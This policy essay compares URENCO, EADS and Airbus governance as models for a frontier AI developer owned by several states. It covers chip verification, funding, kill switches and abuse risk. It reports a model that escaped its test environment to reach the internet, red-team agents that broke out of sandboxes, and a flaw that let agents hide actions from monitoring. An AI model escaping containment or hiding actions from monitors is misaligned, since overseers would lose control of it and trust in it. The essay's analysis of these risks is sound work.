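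In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that inspectors could supervise known chips and track new ones from the factory. They think finding hidden chips is the hardest part. The research group Epoch AI had traced about 78% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had located the buildings for only 15% of them. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could probably find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller sites.

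A small secret site would escape many other checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors can check how chips are used only if they already monitor those chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the design of data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear plants. These checks could rule out hidden rooms full of chips. It also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which are harder to find.

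At a known site, inspectors can already learn a good deal from power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to disguise its work. Meters built into the chips would give better evidence, but Ansari found no working prototype. He cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and bringing them into wide use another four.

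Inspectors also need equipment that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what enters and leaves a group of computers, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to work out from these records whether the computing had followed the rules. Ansari argues that such equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves visible signs. IAEA inspectors work to a similar standard.

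The owners would also want to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of such tests as a separate problem from locating chips or ruling out large training runs.

Co-owners have an advantage over the parties to an arms control treaty, because they can place their own staff inside the firm and demand its records. These powers help an owner monitor the joint developer, but they are much less useful for detecting a secret programme that a partner may be running at its own sites, outside the firm.

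### Paying for each training run

URENCO's capital spending rose by 31% in 2025 to €615.8 million, according to its *Full Year 2025 Audited Results* (2026). The company's operations generated €1,047.4 million in cash that year, so it could expand without asking its owners for money.

At the exchange rate in those results, €615.8 million is about $720 million. The head of Anthropic forecast that a single leading training run in 2026 would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which is seven to fourteen times as much. If current trends continue, Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. This extrapolation may be far too high, but most governments could not afford even a tenth of that amount.

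EFAI has much less to spend. Its private partners have promised €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, partly in computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering adding 100 million hours of processor time a year, equal to about 11,400 processors running continuously. If these were frontier chips, they would be about one in every 1,800 worldwide.

If the owners of a frontier AI developer held equal shares, the one with the least money could limit the whole firm. Three owners splitting a $10 billion training run equally would each pay about $3.3 billion. Under URENCO's rule on new shares, an owner that could not afford its part could also stop the others from paying more.

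The EADS pact avoided this problem by separating votes from money. Under a similar pact, three states could pay $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion and still have equal votes. The largest payer would supply 60% of the money and have a third of the votes. France and Germany accepted smaller gaps than this, but the United States probably would not. MacAskill's plan gives it a 52% share of both the funding and the votes, largely to make the plan politically feasible.

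If an AI developer needed new state funding for every large training run, each parliament would also have a chance to stop it each time. URENCO's owners have no comparable control because the company funds itself.

### The host state's control of the computers

A state can send police into a data centre on its territory, and a shareholder pact cannot physically stop them. A state that co-owned an AI developer but hosted none of its computers would be in much the same position as Iran was with Eurodif's plant in France.

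Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one point. This makes shutdown a dependable last resort for inspectors, but a host that has seized the building controls the same point. It could also try to disconnect any kill switch its partners control. The switches in MacAskill's plan are meant to deter the United States from taking over the project, so they would have to work before American engineers could disable them.

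Spreading the computers over several countries is better protection. If Northland seized the half on its territory, its partners could continue with the other half, provided they also had the weights. But every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. The partners could reduce the risk by storing encrypted copies and splitting the key, though a host that seized the machines during a run might still find the weights unencrypted.

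A host state would find it harder to seize staff than buildings, because foreign engineers could go home. If too many of them left, it would struggle to train the next model, but it could probably keep using the existing one with a much smaller team.

### One incident and three owners

Suppose Northland, Southland and Eastland each own a third of Osprey, an AI developer whose main data centre is in Northland. During training, a model escapes from its test environment and reaches the internet. Eastland wants to stop the run, while the other two want to continue with closer monitoring.

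Under URENCO's rules, Eastland could not get a directive to stop, because such a directive needs all three votes. The Joint Committee's list of subjects also does not include operational emergencies. The closest subject is probably security procedures, so Osprey's treaty would have to list training safety explicitly.

The outcome reverses if the treaty divides training into stages and requires fresh unanimous approval for each one. Eastland can then halt the run by refusing to approve the next stage, though it may have to wait for the current one to end. If each stage lasts 30 days and the model escapes on day four, training can continue for another 26 days. The drafters could close this gap by making the current approval lapse as soon as a model escapes, so that training stops until all three owners renew it.

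Under the EADS pact of 2000, Northland and Southland would have the roles of France and Germany, and Eastland that of Spain. The company's board would decide how to respond to the emergency, and any decision would need seven of its eleven votes. Eastland's one director could not stop the run alone, and Eastland and Northland together would have only six votes. If each stage of the run needed fresh approval, either Northland or Southland could halt it by withholding its five votes, but Eastland still could not.

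Under the 2013 Airbus settlement, none of the three governments could order Osprey to stop or continue the run. The chief executive could stop it at once, and the board could do so by simple majority. Any director Eastland had nominated would not have to follow its wishes. Northland could still close the data centre under its own laws.

If Osprey's managers wanted to publish the weights for anyone to download, this would count under URENCO's rules as transferring the technology outside the three countries, so any one owner could prevent it. Selling access to the model online is harder to classify. It resembles selling enriched uranium more than transferring centrifuge designs, and URENCO's committee does not approve individual sales in the American market.

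Sending the weights to a data centre in a fourth country would also need all three votes under URENCO's rules. Sending them from Northland to Southland might not need a vote, because the export clause in the Treaty of Almelo covers only transfers outside the partners' territories. Eastland might object strongly to this if it feared that Southland's army would use the model. Britain's request for help with military reactor fuel exposed the same gap.

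| Decision | Who must agree under URENCO's rules | Under the EADS pact of 2000 | Under the Airbus settlement of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | All three owners | Both main owners | Managers or a board majority |
| Continue, if each stage needs approval | All three owners | Both main owners | Managers or a board majority |
| Publish the weights | All three owners | Both main owners | Managers or a board majority, within national law |
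| Send the weights to a fourth state | All three owners | Both main owners, and any state whose licence is needed | Managers or a board majority, and any state whose licence is needed |

The EADS column assumes that these decisions would reach the board and need its usual seven votes. In practice, managers under any of the three systems might stop a run themselves and explain the decision to the owners later.

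Requiring unanimity therefore makes it harder to release a model, but also harder to stop a run in an emergency. The owners can restart a run that they stopped by mistake, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A split key would let each owner block access to the stored weights, much as Germany could block Eurofighter sales.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's experience shows that an AI developer may have to act quickly. In September 2026, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training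 after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in August.

During the September pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these faults before restarting.

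One company's management made every decision in those 11 days. URENCO's committee has no deadline for a vote. The treaty gives URENCO four months to accept a research programme, but even that is more than ten times as long as the pause. In a crisis, the ministers of three countries could meet within a day, but an AI agent that has reached the internet can do a great deal in that time.

The owners could let a duty officer at the data centre stop any run immediately and keep the decision to restart for themselves. If restarting needed all three votes, however, any owner could use a safety pause to bargain, for instance by withholding consent until Osprey promised it a new data centre. A time limit would reduce that risk. For example, the pause could end after 14 days unless two of the three owners voted to extend it. Eastland alone could then secure time for an investigation but could not close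 the project.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a different rule in its draft treaty to limit AI development. A technical body makes decisions, and any member of an executive council can veto them. The technical body could act quickly, but if Osprey used this rule, Northland could veto an order to stop a run on its own territory.

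### Whether several owners restrain abuse better than one

A state that controls very capable AI could use it to watch its citizens, attack other countries or keep a leader in power. Supporters of joint ownership argue that several governments would be less likely to abuse the technology than one. Forethought argues that each partner would demand safeguards because it would fear the others. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so sharing control among several democracies is safer than relying on one leader who might be an exception.

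The risk of abuse depends heavily on whether one government can act alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three governments has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the model, independently of the others. If abuse requires any two governments to agree, the chance that it can happen is 2.8%. If it requires all three, the chance is 0.1%. But if one of them, Northland, hosts every computer and can ignore its partners, the chance is 10%, the same as if it owned the developer alone. If each government has its own usable copy of the weights, the chance that at least one of them wants to abuse the model is 27%.

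Joint ownership can therefore make abuse more or less likely, depending on who controls the computers and weights, and equal votes alone are not enough to prevent it. The calculation also assumes that governments decide independently, but allies often share fears and enemies.

Partners may also notice what a single owner would hide. Brundage wants the project to protect whistleblowers, so that staff can quickly expose a false claim by its leaders, and to let everyone know who can change the model's behaviour. MacAskill's draft would forbid training the AI to be loyal to one country or person, and staff from several countries would have good reason to check that this rule was followed.

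Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times. Inspectors from a part-owner could insist on checking such repairs if the owners' agreement gave them that right.

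Ownership does not guarantee attention, though, as the years of undetected bribery at Airbus showed.

Partners could also collude. Three governments that distrust one another may still agree to spy on a common enemy or to share information about their own critics. One government could even ask another to do what its own courts would forbid it to do. Vetoes would not protect the people affected, because only the partners would have them and none would have a reason to use one.

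The governments might also keep the abuse secret. URENCO's three governments release information from their committee only if all of them agree. If a single government owned the developer and hid abuse, its parliament would at least know whom to blame. With three owners, each government could tell its own parliament that the other two insist on secrecy.

A government that owns, regulates and buys from the same firm has conflicting interests. It wants dividends as a shareholder, safety as a regulator, and capability and speed as a military customer. Britain already has all three roles at URENCO, now that it has asked the company for help with military reactor fuel. At an AI developer, an official who finds a dangerous fault in a model might work for the same government that is waiting to use it. Brundage thinks strong security requires close government involvement, but fears that the national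 security establishment could capture the project.

Britain's request is also the best evidence of how far partners restrain one another. The Treaty of Almelo protects the partners much better against transfers to outsiders than against military use by a nuclear-armed partner. An AI treaty modelled on it would have the same weakness unless it also limited how the owners themselves could use the model.

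Replacing competing developers with one project would concentrate power in another way. Belfield accepts that his allied project could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. The project's managers might then be able to resist an owner. Sastry and colleagues raise a similar concern about giving several parties a veto over large training runs. Vetoes make it harder for one actor to impose a risk on everyone, but they also give each holder great power over a technology that others need.

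Governments can supervise AI developers without owning them, which at least avoids the conflict between the roles of owner and regulator. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A testing body with no shares in a developer would not lose dividends by delaying a release. But it would have less access than an owner and would depend on national governments to enforce its findings.

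### Those without a vote

Most countries would have no say in a developer owned by a few states. Forethought admits that its proposed membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that a wider group may not be feasible.

MacAskill's plan would compensate outside countries that gave up training frontier models. It would reserve 10% of the equity for countries that keep to the rules, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If 190 countries qualified and the project paid out $100 billion in profit, a country of ten million people would receive about $32 million, or roughly $3 a person. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate the qualifying countries' sovereignty.

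The owners would judge whether an outside country was keeping to the agreement, and that country would have no vote on the ruling. If they ruled against it, it would lose its payments and its access to the project's models, and could no longer trade in AI products. Outside countries would also have given up the programme that might have been their best source of bargaining power. Belfield leaves open what the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America could bargain with instead.

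European governments already worry that such decisions could go against them. At the launch of EFAI, Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year, according to CursDeGuvernare. A European developer would reduce its members' dependence on those two countries, but countries outside Europe might then depend on its owners in the same way.

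Citizens of the owner states would be better placed than outsiders, but not by much. Their parliament could refuse money for the next training run, and they could vote out their own government, but that government would control only one of the three votes. If the owners adopted the secrecy of URENCO's committee, citizens might not learn how their own representative had voted.

Sastry and colleagues recommend several safeguards for governments that control computing power, including independent inspectors, review by the courts and public reports. A treaty could require all of these for a joint developer. It could also require each government's vote to be published after a fixed delay, so that voters could hold at least their own government responsible.
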